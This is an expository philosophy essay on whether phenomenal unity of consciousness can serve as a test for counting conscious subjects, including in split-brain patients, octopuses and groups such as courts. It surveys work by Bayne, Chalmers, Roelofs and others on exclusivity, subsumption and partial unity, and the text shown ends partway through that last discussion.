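# The unity of consciousness as a test for a single subject, and its application to groups of people

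## What the test says and the terms it uses

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at any one moment come together as parts of a single conscious state. For example, a person at a desk might see a screen, hear traffic outside and think about what happened yesterday. There is something it is like for that person to have each of these experiences, and also something it is like to have them all at once, which a list of the separate experiences would leave out. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, compares this scene with one in which three people in different places have one experience each. Their three experiences could be just like those of the person at the desk, but nobody has them together.

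Some philosophers use whether experiences are unified as a guide to how many conscious subjects are present. On this view, unified experiences belong to one subject, and experiences that are not unified must belong to more than one. The test is interesting when it is unclear how many subjects there are, as with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. It can also be applied to groups, to ask whether a company, a team or a species could be a subject with experiences of its own.

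### Phenomenal unity and access unity

The standard definitions come from Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have them together. They need not concern the same object or make sense together. A pain in the shoulder and the sound of a bird are unrelated, but there is something it is like for a person to feel one while hearing the other. The person also does not have to notice the unity. Bayne (2010), in *The Phenomenal Field*, describes an evening in a Paris café, with a rumba on the stereo, a bartender mixing a drink and a vague anxiety in the background, and holds that all of these were unified in the experience of someone who was not thinking about their unity.

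Two states have access unity, or are access-unified, when their contents are jointly available to a person for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. The person at the desk can say "the screen is on and there is a lorry outside", or close the window to concentrate on the screen. The person does not have to be using the information at the time.

Access unity and phenomenal unity go together in ordinary life, so they are easy to confuse. Bayne and Chalmers separate them using an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters on a screen for a quarter of a second. After the letters disappeared, he played a tone that told viewers which row to report. They got an average of 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row the tone indicated, but only 4.5 of the twelve when asked to report the whole display. Each row seems to have been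 available to them, but not all the rows together, which is a failure of access unity. There was presumably still something it was like to see the whole display, whether as twelve sharp letters or as blurred shapes, so there is no reason to think that phenomenal unity failed too.

Bayne and Chalmers do not treat the case as proof. The viewers may have had all the letters in mind for an instant and lost some while reporting them. The experiment measured the letters they reported, and the claim about phenomenal unity rests on what it is plausibly like to look at such a display. The same difficulty affects almost any evidence about unity. Experimenters can observe what people report and do, which bears directly on access unity, but they need a further argument to draw conclusions about phenomenal unity, which is what the test is about.

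### The test and its two halves

A subject of experience, or subject, is whatever has an experience. Under the unity test, experiences belong to one subject if and only if they are phenomenally unified. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, state the test in this form while asking whether some animals might contain several subjects each. They treat it as a working method, and point out that counting subjects requires only a reliable stand-in for them and can leave open what subjects fundamentally are.

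"If and only if" joins two claims that could be true or false separately. The Unity Thesis is the claim that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be phenomenally unified. This would be trivial if "unified" just meant "belonging to the same subject". But phenomenal unity is a substantial requirement, since one can at least raise the possibility of a person who has two experiences at once without there being anything it is like to have both together. The thesis implies that two simultaneous experiences that are not unified belong to different subjects, and Gottlieb and Fischer use this implication as their test.

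The converse, the sufficiency claim, is that if experiences are phenomenally unified, they belong to exactly one subject.

How useful the Unity Thesis is as a test depends on how strongly we read the word "must". Bayne and Chalmers suspect that a subject with disunified experiences is impossible and perhaps incoherent, though they are not certain the thesis is true. Writing alone seven years later, Bayne defends the more modest claim that we have no good reason to think any human being has ever had a divided consciousness. On this view, new kinds of surgery might divide a human consciousness, and other species might already have divided ones. The modest version is easier to defend but much less useful for groups, because we cannot infer what to expect of a company from a generalisation about how human brains work.

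Most of the debate has been about the Unity Thesis. Roelofs (2016) found no comparable discussion of the sufficiency claim and suggested that philosophers had thought it too obvious to need one, since it seems that the relation that unifies my experiences could not also unify them with an experience I do not have. This reasoning relies on subsumption (unified experiences are contained in one larger experience) and exclusivity (an experience belongs to only one subject). Roelofs disputes exclusivity. The neglect of the sufficiency claim is unfortunate for the study of groups. We can use the lack of unity between several people's experiences to argue that they are separate subjects, but we need the sufficiency claim to argue from unity among their experiences that they together make up one subject.

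The topic is much older than these labels. Descartes argued in 1641 that the mind could not be material, because it has no parts and everything material does. Kant rejected the argument but kept unity at the centre of his account of knowledge, holding that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. Brentano came closest to the modern thesis in 1874, arguing that a person's conscious states at a time are all unified and perhaps have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), the topic then nearly disappeared in the early twentieth century, when behaviourists distrusted talk of the mind and logical atomists cared more about the elements of thought than about what joins them. It returned with new commentaries on Kant in the 1960s and with Nagel's *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), which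 brought the split-brain operations to philosophers' attention. By the time of Hurley's British Academy lecture (1994), the problem had roughly its present form, which is to explain how mental states that are together in one consciousness differ from simultaneous states in separate ones.

### What "subject" can mean

Defining a subject as whatever has an experience leaves open what kind of thing a subject is. Writers on the unity of consciousness have proposed at least four answers.

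In the thinnest sense, a subject is a bundle of unified experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) use this definition in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. If a man tastes a cake dipped in tea, and his experiences of the warmth, the taste and a childhood memory are all unified with one another, those experiences make up one subject. An experience unified with nothing else would be a subject by itself. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that this usage is unusual, and they do not claim that subjects so defined are the same as persons or bodies. They want to isolate the experiences from everything else that normally comes with them.

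A subject might instead be a mind, a system of perceptions, beliefs and intentions that affect one another. Gottlieb and Fischer describe two ways of telling minds apart. The first is to look for systems that can do cognitive work independently. The visual cortex wouldn't qualify, because it couldn't do its work if a surgeon removed it. The second, which they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, is to look at how mental states affect each other. Within a mind, seeing a dog can directly produce the belief that a dog is there. One mind's states affect another's only through behaviour and perception, as when I learn what you saw by watching what you point to. Neither method uses consciousness as a criterion, so some of the minds counted may have no experiences.

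For working purposes, Bayne treats each organism as one subject, so he counts subjects by counting human beings. He does this mainly because the boundaries between animals are easy to find, and any other choice would make the Unity Thesis far harder to assess. The choice is one of convenience, and in the last chapter of the same book he argues for a different view of the self.

The remaining candidate is the person, the being we talk to and hold responsible. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter (2018) distinguishes persons from minds, arguing that a human being after split-brain surgery is still one person but has two minds, each a subject of experience. This seems impossible to many people. In *Split brains*, Schechter (2017) attributes their resistance partly to the strong conceptual, social and moral ties between being one person and having one unified mind.

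In a split-brain patient, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main nerve tract joining the hemispheres. If the experiences arising in one hemisphere are not unified with those in the other, the patient is one organism and, if Schechter is right, one person, but two minds and two bundles of experiences.

The meaning of "subject" also determines whether the test could be refuted. If subjects are bundles, the test is very nearly true by definition, provided bundles do not overlap, and no discovery about brains or companies could refute it. If subjects are organisms, one animal with two separate streams of experience would refute the Unity Thesis, and two animals whose experiences were unified with each other would refute the sufficiency claim. So two philosophers who agree that a patient's experiences are divided may disagree about whether the patient is a counterexample to the Unity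 Thesis only because they disagree about what a subject is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that knowing the structure of a split-brain patient's experience does not by itself settle whether the patient remains a single subject.

### Experiences have to come first

Phenomenal unity is a relation between experiences, so the test applies only where there are experiences. Gottlieb and Fischer say this explicitly, and they separate the step of establishing that experiences are present from the later step of sorting them into subjects. The test is used in the later step, to count subjects rather than to detect consciousness.

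About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms, which do much of their own sensing and steering. Some writers have wondered whether an octopus might be as many as nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. Unity can help answer this only after someone shows that an arm has any experience at all. Skilful behaviour doesn't show this, because much perception is unconscious. Gottlieb and Fischer cite a patient who, after brain damage, was unaware of one side of what was in front of her. Shown drawings of two houses, one with flames on the side she missed, she consistently said she would rather live in the other. Information about the fire seems to have guided her choice without her experiencing it.

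### Groups

Organised groups take in information and act on it too. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent in general terms and then asks which groups meet the definition. An agent has states that function as beliefs, representing how things are, and states that function as desires, representing how it would like things to be. It can act on the desires in light of the beliefs. A group agent is an organised group that meets these conditions. A court or a company, for example, forms judgements and aims and acts on them. The shoppers in a supermarket are not a group agent. Two people carrying a piano downstairs do not become one just by acting together, because each can intend that they carry it together without the pair having any beliefs or aims beyond those of the two individuals.

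The definition is about how a system works, so meeting it doesn't show whether the system has experiences. List accepts that the FBI is aware of certain facts in an investigation, meaning that it holds the information explicitly and can report and use it. Whether there is anything it is like to be the FBI is a separate question. A group can also come close to access unity by ordinary means. Schechter, introducing *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, imagines writing several emails to an organisation's customer service. Replies that combined the contents of all the messages would suggest a single correspondent. They could equally come from several employees who had shared the messages, and nobody would think that sharing them had joined the employees' experiences.

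Someone who says that a group is conscious could mean either of two things. One is that the group has pooled experience, meaning that its members' experiences are phenomenally unified with one another. Roelofs tentatively suggests that a social group might have a unified consciousness if and only if its members' experiences were unified across the boundaries between them. The other is that the group has group-level experience, an experience of its own that is distinct from anything its members feel. List asks whether groups have this second kind of experience, setting aside both the members' own experiences and what it feels like to take part in a joint action. If everybody in a crowd feels at one with everybody else, that alone shows only that many individuals have this feeling.

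Suppose that the experiences of three judges on a court were pooled. By the sufficiency claim, those experiences would belong to exactly one subject, so there would be one subject rather than three sharing a consciousness. Roelofs resists this result, and wants the members to survive as subjects inside the whole. If the court instead had a group-level experience, the judges could remain as separate from each other as before. The court would be a fourth subject, provided that its experience was not unified with any of theirs. But someone would first have to show that the court had an experience, and the unity test doesn't help with that.

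## Arguments on whether unified experiences must belong to exactly one subject

The sufficiency claim, which would leave only one subject if three judges had pooled experience, can look too obvious to need an argument. Roelofs reconstructs the reasoning behind it from three premises:

- Subsumption: when two experiences are phenomenally unified, a further experience contains both, so that anyone who has it has the other two.
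- Ownership: every experience has a subject.
- Exclusivity: an experience that belongs to one subject does not belong to any other subject at the same time.

Suppose that the sight of a red door (e1) and the sound of a bell (e2) are unified.

1. By subsumption, there is an experience e3, of seeing the door while hearing the bell, that contains both e1 and e2.
2. By ownership, some subject S has e3.
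3. Anyone who has e3 has e1 and e2, so S has both.
4. By exclusivity, no other subject has e1 and no other subject has e2.
5. So e1 and e2 belong to exactly one subject.

Steps 1 to 3 use only subsumption and ownership to establish that at least one subject has both experiences. Step 4 adds exclusivity, which rules out any other subject of either experience. Without exclusivity, S could have both experiences while a second person had only the sight and a third had only the sound.

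Steps 1 to 3 imply that if the judges had pooled experience, some subject S would have to have all of it, whether or not exclusivity is true. It would remain open whether the judges were still subjects too. These steps don't establish what kind of thing S is, so showing that S was the court would take further argument.

### Doubts about subsumption and ownership

Some philosophers reject subsumption because they cannot find a larger experience that contains all their others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Hill has looked for one and failed, and that Bayne disagrees with him about what introspection reveals. Another worry is that if an experience is partly defined by its object, an all-encompassing experience would need an all-encompassing object, and there doesn't seem to be one. Roelofs keeps subsumption, arguing that if there were nothing it was like to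 have two experiences together, it would be hard to see why anyone should call them unified. This seems right, given how Bayne and Chalmers define phenomenal unity. The argument requires only that unity and subsumption always occur together, not that unity consists in subsumption.

Michael Tye holds that a person has only one experience at a time, with complex content. On his view, "the sight of the door" and "the sound of the bell" describe the same experience, so nobody could have one without the other. This would support the sufficiency claim, since it rules out a subject who has only part of what is unified. Roelofs rejects Tye's view, as consistency requires.

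Denying ownership means allowing experiences that nobody has, a position Madden (2024) discusses in *Personal Identity and the Self* as the "no-bearer" theory. Roelofs replies that an experience is defined by what it is like to undergo it, which seems to require something that undergoes it. This reply works best if a subject can be very minimal. If a subject needs a stable, lasting psychology, it is less obvious that every experience has one, but more plausible that an experience could have only one. A defender of the derivation must therefore use "subject" in the same sense in both premises.

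Roelofs also wants to keep ownership because, without it, unity between several subjects could never explain the consciousness of a larger subject made up of them. The experience that contained all of theirs would belong to nobody. Someone who wants that explanation has a good reason to hope that ownership is true, but this isn't evidence that it is.

### Whether two subjects can share an experience

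Most philosophers who mention exclusivity find it plausible or even self-evident, but Roelofs thinks it conflates two claims. Strong exclusivity is the claim that an experience cannot belong to two distinct (non-identical) subjects. Weak exclusivity is the claim that it cannot belong to two discrete subjects, meaning two that have no parts in common. A hand and the arm it is part of are distinct but not discrete. The derivation needs strong exclusivity, which Roelofs rejects while being willing to keep the weak version.

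The main argument for strong exclusivity starts from the premise that an instance of a property seems to be determined by which property it is, what has it and when. If an experience is a subject's having a certain property at a certain time, then different subjects must have different experiences, however similar.

Roelofs answers that this rule fails for wholes and parts even in ordinary physical cases. A car has a scratch when its roof has one, and there is only one scratch. When my liver metabolises alcohol, so do I, and this is a single process. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolise alcohol, but there is still only one process. Or suppose a person weighs 60 kg, and the head, the torso and each of the four limbs weigh 10 kg. If the weight of the whole were added to the weights of the parts, the person would weigh 120 kg on a scale.

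So the rule needs adjusting, and Roelofs suggests several ways to do it. We could identify a property instance by a set of overlapping things that have it, by the smallest thing that has it, or by the largest. On any of these versions, my brain and I could have the same headache if both of us were subjects, but two people in different rooms could not.

These examples remove a reason for believing strong exclusivity, but they don't show that it is false. Wholes share only some properties with their parts. My hand and I can share a scratch, for example, but not a total weight. Someone could accept everything Roelofs says about scratches and livers and still hold that having an experience is like having a total weight, so that only one of several overlapping things can have a given experience. They would need a reason based on the nature of experience, since the general theory of properties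 is no longer a reason to believe it.

One argument that two subjects cannot share an experience appeals to privacy. I know my headache directly and you can only infer it from what I say and do, whereas we are equally well placed to know about a door. If having an experience is what lets a subject know it directly, two subjects who shared an experience could both know it directly, and it would no longer be private. Roelofs replies that privacy, like exclusivity, has a weak version, which rules out only that two subjects with no parts in common both know one experience directly. Headaches would still differ greatly from doors, because only a subject involved in the occurrence of a headache could know it directly, while anyone could in principle know about a door. I find this convincing. The intuition that experience is private comes from thinking about other people, and it is hard to see how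 it could settle whether I share my headache with my brain.

Schechter uses exclusivity in an argument about split-brain patients, claiming that if the two hemispheres support different subjects, no experience can belong to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that two subjects might share part of their physical basis, and that the shared part might be enough to produce an experience. This is a fairly concrete account of how two subjects could share an experience, although nobody knows whether it ever happens.

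If we can defend only weak exclusivity, we can still derive a weaker form of the sufficiency claim. Whenever two experiences are unified, at least one subject has both, and any two subjects who have both must overlap. This is too weak for the unity test, because several overlapping subjects could have both experiences.

### Two people with radio implants

Roelofs applies this to two people with radio transmitters in their brains that unify some of their experiences. If Anna sees the red door, Ben hears the bell, and the transmitters unify these two experiences, Anna still doesn't hear the bell and Ben still doesn't see the door.

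Subsumption implies that there is an experience of seeing the door while hearing the bell, and ownership implies that somebody has it. Anna can't have it, because she doesn't hear the bell, and Ben can't, because he doesn't see the door. A stranger can't have it either, because the stranger would then share Anna's experience without sharing any parts with her, which weak exclusivity rules out. The subject must therefore overlap both Anna and Ben, and the natural candidate is the pair. Roelofs concludes that the pair, or some larger group to which both belong, must be or become a conscious subject. Anna and Ben would remain as separate from each other as before.

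Someone who believes strong exclusivity has to say either that the implants could never unify the two experiences, or that once they did, a single subject would have both. In the second case, there would be no Anna who saw the door without hearing the bell.

Weak exclusivity requires only that the new subject overlap Anna and Ben, not that it contain the whole of either. It might consist of the parts of Anna's brain that handle vision, the parts of Ben's that handle hearing, and the implants. It would then be odd to say that the pair was conscious, just as it would be odd to say that a court was conscious because of activity in a few parts of the judges' brains. So we need a further reason to say that the group is the subject.

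The example also assumes that the implants produce phenomenal unity. Even if transmission were perfect, Ben might instead have a new experience of his own, caused by Anna's and just like it. So the example shows what would follow if two people's experiences were unified, but not how to find out whether they were. Twins with joined brains are the closest real case, but they differ from Anna and Ben because they already share parts.

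### The objection from interdependence

Pierfrancesco Basile and Sam Coleman have argued that two subjects with different total experiences could not share any experience. They start by observing that unified experiences affect each other. If three incomplete black circles are arranged in the right way, we see a white triangle lying on top of them, whereas we would see any one of them alone as a circle with a piece cut out. Moods can similarly change how a sensation feels. Some philosophers think that all of a person's simultaneous experiences affect one another in this way, though many would accept only the more obvious cases.

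Suppose that a large subject has unified experiences of red and blue, and that a smaller subject inside it shares the red but not the blue. The red feels to the large subject the way red feels alongside blue, but it should feel to the small subject the way red feels by itself. An experience is defined by how it feels, so one experience cannot feel both ways. Coleman similarly holds that experience "excludes, as well as includes". He imagines one subject whose experience is entirely red and another whose experience is entirely blue. If they combined, he argues, the resulting subject would have to experience each colour to the exclusion of everything else, which is impossible.

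Roelofs thinks the mistake is in the claim about the small subject. The character of an experience is affected by the other experiences it is unified with. The red is unified with the blue, so it feels to both subjects the way red feels alongside blue, even though the small subject doesn't have the blue. Basile and Coleman's conclusion requires a different principle, that an experience is affected by whatever else its subject is experiencing, and the examples of triangles and moods don't support it. If someone had two disunified experiences at once, we would hardly expect them to affect each other just because they belonged to the same person.

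Roelofs also distinguishes lacking an experience of blue from having an experience that feels as if it excludes blue. A large subject that experiences blue could have a part that does not, just as a house with asbestos in the roof can have a kitchen that is free of asbestos. To get a contradiction, Coleman needs the part to have an experience that feels as if it excludes blue.

I think this reply succeeds against Basile and Coleman's version of the argument, but it means that joining a larger consciousness could change a subject a great deal. If all unified experiences affect one another, a judge whose experiences became unified with those of the other judges might find that everything felt different. Roelofs has shown that a subject could survive inside a larger one, but not that its point of view would stay the same. Bayne and Chalmers accept something similar for a single person. If seeing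 a car alters what it is like to see a book, the larger experience contains the altered experience of the book, and the person may never have had the unaltered one.

William James went further and held that consciousness of the whole alphabet is a twenty-seventh experience, which replaces the twenty-six experiences of single letters. If the original experiences disappear whenever a larger one arises, the judges would have no experiences left to share with the whole, and the sufficiency claim would be easier to defend. But James needs to show that experiences cannot be combined without being replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that phenomenal unity may be the relation that combines them while keeping them distinct, and treats James's point as more of a challenge than an argument.

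### The objection from unimaginability

Roelofs's reply to Basile and Coleman implies that Anna's experience of the door could be affected by a sound she doesn't hear. It is hard to imagine what this would be like for her, and some people will conclude that the idea makes no sense.

Bayne, following James Van Cleve, distinguishes two ways something can be inconceivable. A thing is strongly inconceivable to me if it strikes me as impossible, and weakly inconceivable if I merely cannot see that it is possible. Unity between Anna and Ben is at least weakly inconceivable to most people. Bayne thinks weak inconceivability is some reason to doubt an idea, so Roelofs tries to remove that doubt by describing what such unity might feel like.

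The description relies on what philosophers of perception call co-presentation. When I look at a coffee cup, I see only the front, but the cup looks like it has a back, which I am aware of without seeing. Roelofs suggests that we are often aware of other people's feelings in a similar way. I can see from a friend's face that she is angry, without working it out, while also being aware that I do not feel the anger as she does. Unity between subjects would be like this, except that I would be aware of the other person's experience through an experience of my own rather than through a face. To Anna, her experience of the door would seem like the near side of something whose far side was Ben's experience of the bell.

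One might object that unity is supposed to be the same relation within a person as between people, but when I look at my screen, I am not aware of the sound of the traffic as something hidden from me. Roelofs answers with the example of a cup that has a mirror behind it. When I look directly at the cup, its back is hidden, though the front still looks like the front of something with a back, and I can see the back in the mirror. Each of my experiences might likewise point to the others without containing them, and I would notice nothing missing because I also have the others.

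Anna could be aware of Ben's experience in this way without knowing even roughly what it was like, because co-presentation can give very little information. For example, someone who glimpses a movement outside a window at night may see it as the movement of some huge animal without having any idea of its shape.

I'm not sure the original objection needed such an elaborate answer. I can't imagine having both your experiences and mine from a single point of view while they remain separate, but this doesn't make me doubt that there are two of us. Perhaps we should expect to be bad at imagining any arrangement of experiences that nobody could have from a single point of view. Still, Roelofs has made the idea a little easier to understand, and has given people who wanted a positive description one they can criticise.

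The description would do little to help find cases of unity. Roelofs notes that people sometimes know a parent or a teacher so well that they can't think about anything without also thinking of how that person would see it. This can continue after the person has died, so it can't consist in the two people's present experiences being unified. Roelofs accepts that real unity would need something more, such as a current flow of information from one subject to the other. Members of a group could therefore feel each other's experiences as the far side of their own without any of those experiences being unified.

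### Too many subjects

If subjects can overlap and share experiences, there may be far too many of them. Suppose that my brain is conscious and that I am too. My brain without one particular neuron is almost the same as my whole brain, so it is hard to see why it should not also be conscious. The same argument applies to each of the billions of other neurons we could leave out, so there would be billions of subjects where I am. Trenton Merricks and Peter Unger have both discussed overlapping parts of this kind. Hilary Putnam and Giulio Tononi avoid the problem by building a ban on conscious beings inside conscious beings into their theories, but the ban needs some justification other than giving a convenient number of subjects.

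The number of subjects also grows quickly for groups. Three judges with pooled experience might make up seven subjects: each judge, each pair of judges, and all three together. With nine judges there would be 511, one for each way of choosing at least one judge. The premises don't imply that all of these subjects exist. Subsumption implies that any two judges' experiences are contained in a single experience, and ownership implies that this experience has a subject, but that subject could be the whole court. To get a separate subject for each pair, we would have to add the premise that every unified collection of experiences has a subject that experiences nothing else. Roelofs doesn't say this, and someone who wants fewer subjects has good reason to deny it.

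*Combining Minds*, a doctoral thesis (Roelofs 2015), gives a fuller defence of the view that conscious beings can be made up of conscious beings. The view concerns only what is possible. Saying that a subject could have subjects as parts does not commit anyone to saying that any actual parts of people, such as brains without a neuron, are conscious. This helps with the billions of subjects in my chair, but it doesn't support the sufficiency claim, which is meant to hold in every possible case. One possible pair of overlapping subjects with the same unified experiences would refute that claim.

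The other idea is that a whole may be nothing over and above its parts. Once the parts exist and stand in the right relations, nothing more is needed for the whole to exist. If so, the extra subjects do not add extra experiences. When my brain and I share a headache, there is one headache, just as the scale reads 60 kg. This is a good answer to the worry that my pain would count a billion times over.

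This view is less helpful for using unity to count subjects, because two subjects would still have the headache. Someone counting subjects could ignore any that are part of a larger one, much as we weigh a person without adding the weight of the limbs again. The judges would then drop out of the count as soon as their experiences became unified. The sufficiency claim also implies that they would disappear at that point, but here they would disappear only from the count, and each of them might still be having experiences.

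If subjects overlap, it is also hard to know which of them one is. Suppose a large part of me can think "I am a whole human being" and has all the evidence for this that I have. That part is mistaken and I am not, but neither of us can tell which one we are. Roelofs recognises this problem for self-knowledge and devotes a chapter to it. The problem is less pressing for the judges, who can each see that the court has other members.

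### Making the claim true by definition

A philosopher who rejects these conclusions can define subjects so that each unified collection of experiences has exactly one. Bayne and Chalmers consider a definition of this kind, which starts with experiences and the relation of subsumption. They define a phenomenal field as an experience that no other experience contains, and a subject as whatever corresponds to such a field. The judges would then stop being subjects once their experiences became unified, because a larger experience would contain all of their separate ones.

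Bayne and Chalmers point out that this definition doesn't explain why experiences come in unified fields. Similarly, defining a country as the territory of a government wouldn't explain why a country has only one government. They also note that the definition allows one experience to lie inside two different fields, neither of which is part of anything larger. The experience would then belong to two subjects. So even this definition doesn't give us exclusivity unless we add that fields never overlap, which assumes what Roelofs denies.

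In *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, Duindam (2019) argues that the other half of the unity test, the Unity Thesis, is trivial however it is stated. Bayne and Chalmers never define "subject", so Duindam looks for a meaning that would suit their thesis. It can't mean "person", or anything that requires thought or knowledge, because the thesis is meant to cover every conscious being. That leaves something like "conscious mind". Duindam sees no way to tell conscious minds apart without assuming a solution to the mind-body problem, except by asking whether there is a single thing it is like to be each one. In that case, the thesis amounts only to the claim that a unified stream of consciousness is unified.

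Duindam finds one definition that would give the thesis some content. A subject could be a network of experiences in which each is unified with at least one other, even if they aren't all unified together. But this would count subjects correctly only if no experience belonged to two networks, and Duindam thinks a definition should not settle whether this is so. Duindam also thinks Roelofs has shown that it is at least logically possible for two subjects to share an experience.

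If subjects are unified streams, and streams can share experiences, then two unified experiences might both lie in the part that two streams share, and so belong to two subjects. Duindam doesn't draw this conclusion, but it means that the definition that makes the Unity Thesis trivial leaves the sufficiency claim open, and possibly false. At most half of the unity test is therefore a matter of definition.

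Duindam recommends asking questions that we can't answer just from the meanings of the words. We could ask whether any human being has ever had disunified experiences, which Duindam takes to be the question in Bayne's later work. We could also ask whether a person, or a being with moral obligations, must have a fully unified consciousness. If obligations did require this, a company without a unified consciousness could have none. That would be a surprising result for company law, and it suggests that when we say a company has obligations, we aren't saying anything about its experiences.

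### Explaining unity by the subject

Christopher Peacocke, in *The Mirror of the World* (2014), reverses the explanation, holding that experiences are unified because they belong to the same subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a family. We could say that John and Mary are related because they are both Jacksons, or because a chain of parents and children connects them. Peacocke's account is of the first kind. The Encyclopedia raises the concern that such accounts may explain very little. If all we know about what makes something one subject is that its experiences are unified, we learn nothing from being told that they are unified because they belong to one subject.

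Peacocke also thinks that subjects and experiences depend on each other, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Mirror of the World*. An experience is a state that there is something it is like for a subject to be in, and a subject is a thing capable of being in such states. Each subject also has an "integrating apparatus", the physical system that brings together its perceptions, sensations and thoughts. Earlier and later experiences belong to the same subject only if the same apparatus underlies them. This could give us what Duindam thought we lacked, a way of counting subjects that doesn't start from unity.

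The reviewer tests the account by imagining an integrating apparatus divided into two halves that are connected by radio and together still produce the same unified experiences. Peacocke holds that a fully unified conscious state must belong to a single subject, so he has to say that this is one subject with its apparatus in two places. This example divides a single brain, whereas Roelofs's connects two, but the results could be very similar. Peacocke would count one subject in both cases. Roelofs would agree that there was at least one but leave open whether the two halves were also subjects.

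The reviewer notes that Peacocke treats this case differently from changes over time. If surgeons replaced every part of a brain within half a second, Peacocke would say that the original subject had ceased to exist, even if the stream of consciousness continued without a break, and that the later subject was under an illusion about its past. So for Peacocke, a physical change can end a subject even when experience is continuous, but experiences unified at one time always belong to one subject, whatever the physical apparatus. The reviewer finds it incredible that one's own stream of consciousness could continue without one, and would use experience to identify the subject in both cases.

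It would be just as consistent to count subjects by their apparatus in both cases. Then two systems that jointly produced a unified experience could still be two subjects, and the sufficiency claim would be false. Peacocke avoids this only because he counts anything that produces a unified experience as a single apparatus. But then we have to know whether experiences are unified before we can count the apparatuses, so we can't use that count as an independent check on the sufficiency claim.

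In *The unity of consciousness: subjects and objectivity*, Schechter (2013) presents a general dilemma in a critique of Bayne. If we identify the subject with something whose consciousness is necessarily unified, we cannot use it to explain the objective structure of consciousness, because we would already have to know which experiences are unified to know where one subject ends and another begins. If we identify the subject with an animal, we can count subjects by looking, but we give up the conceptual connection between being a subject and having a single perspective.

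The same choice arises for groups. If a subject is by definition something with unified experiences, then asking whether a court is a subject is the same as asking whether it has unified experiences, so the definition does not help us answer the question. We could instead count organisations, as Bayne counts animals, and it is usually easy to tell how many courts or companies there are. But knowing that there was one court would not tell us whether there was one perspective in the courtroom, or three, or four.

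## Arguments on whether unity always gives a definite number of subjects

Someone who asks whether a courtroom contains one perspective, or three, or four, assumes that the answer is a whole number. The unity test easily gives a whole number if any two experiences are either definitely unified or definitely not, and if unity is transitive. Philosophers have challenged both conditions.

### Transitivity and two ways of counting

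Phenomenal unity is transitive if, whenever experience A is unified with experience B and B with experience C, A is also unified with C. Being the same height as someone is transitive, but living next door to someone isn't. Bayne accepts that transitivity can fail for experiences spread over time. The first note of a tune may be unified with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, because the first has faded before the third begins. The dispute is about simultaneous experiences.

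Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, illustrates partial unity with the taste of a cookie, the sound of a bell and the sight of an aeroplane. Suppose there is something it is like to taste the cookie while hearing the bell, and something it is like to hear the bell while seeing the aeroplane, but nothing it is like to taste the cookie while seeing the aeroplane.

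We could count subjects by finding the largest sets in which every experience is unified with every other. There are two such sets, taste-and-bell and bell-and-aeroplane, so this method gives two subjects that share the experience of the bell. Or we could assign two experiences to the same subject whenever a series of unified pairs connects them. The bell connects the taste to the aeroplane, so this method gives only one subject.

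| Unified pairs | Subjects, counting largest fully unified sets | Subjects, counting connected chains |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Taste–bell and bell–aeroplane | 2 | 1 |
| Taste–bell | 2 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 3 |

If unity is transitive, the two rules always agree. In a chain A–B–C–D, A is unified with C by transitivity, and therefore also with D. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length, so all the experiences in a connected chain are unified with one another, and the chain is itself one of the largest sets. If unity is not transitive, the rules can disagree by a lot. Five experiences in a row, each unified only with its neighbours, make four subjects if each largest set of mutually unified experiences counts as a subject, but only one if each connected chain does.

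The unity test implies that unity is transitive. If the taste and the bell belong to exactly one subject, and so do the bell and the aeroplane, both pairs must belong to the same subject, because the bell has only one. The taste and the aeroplane then belong to that subject too, so the test requires them to be unified. A real case of partial unity would therefore refute the test. If we counted two subjects, the bell would belong to both, contrary to the sufficiency claim. If we counted one, that subject would have two experiences that were not unified, contrary to the Unity Thesis.

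Transitivity would also prevent people from pooling just a few of their experiences. In Roelofs's example, implants unify Anna's experience of a red door with Ben's experience of a bell. Suppose Anna also has a toothache, which is unified with her experience of the door. If unity is transitive, her toothache is unified with Ben's experience of the bell, and so with everything else Ben is experiencing. A single link would therefore merge the two streams completely. Anyone who thinks group members could pool some experiences but not others has to reject transitivity.

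### Whether partial unity is possible

Michael Lockwood, an early defender of partial unity, asked in 1989 what would happen if surgeons cut a conscious patient's corpus callosum one fibre at a time, over hours or even years. He thought it hardly plausible that one consciousness would suddenly become two at a particular cut. Partial unity allows stages in between. If each hemisphere supports ten experiences, there are 100 pairs made up of one experience from each side, and these pairs could lose their unity a few at a time.

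Transitivity is attractive mainly because it seems obvious. If the taste is experienced together with the bell, and the bell together with the aeroplane, it seems that all three must be experienced together. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, suggests that we find this obvious because we picture consciousness as a kind of space. Any two points in a space are together in it, so any two experiences in one mind seem bound to be together too. Introspection gives this picture only weak apparent support, because we attend to two experiences at once when we compare them, and so could hardly expect to find a pair that wasn't unified.

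Lockwood's *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* summarises a related principle that Hurley proposed for thoughts: if the thought that p and the thought that q occur at the same time in the same consciousness, then so does the thought that p and q. A similar principle for experiences would mean that the experiences of the taste and the aeroplane could not be in one consciousness without being unified. But it would not rule out the pattern itself, because we could still say that these experiences were in two different consciousnesses that shared the experience of the bell.

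The most common objection to partial unity is that nobody can imagine what it would be like. Lockwood himself later admitted that he couldn't, and that he wasn't wholly persuaded the idea made sense. Being unable to imagine it proves little by itself, since we can't imagine what echolocation is like for a bat either. A more careful version of the objection is that nothing would count as imagining partial unity. If I imagine the taste, the bell and the aeroplane together, I have unified all three, and if I leave one out, I have imagined only part of the case.

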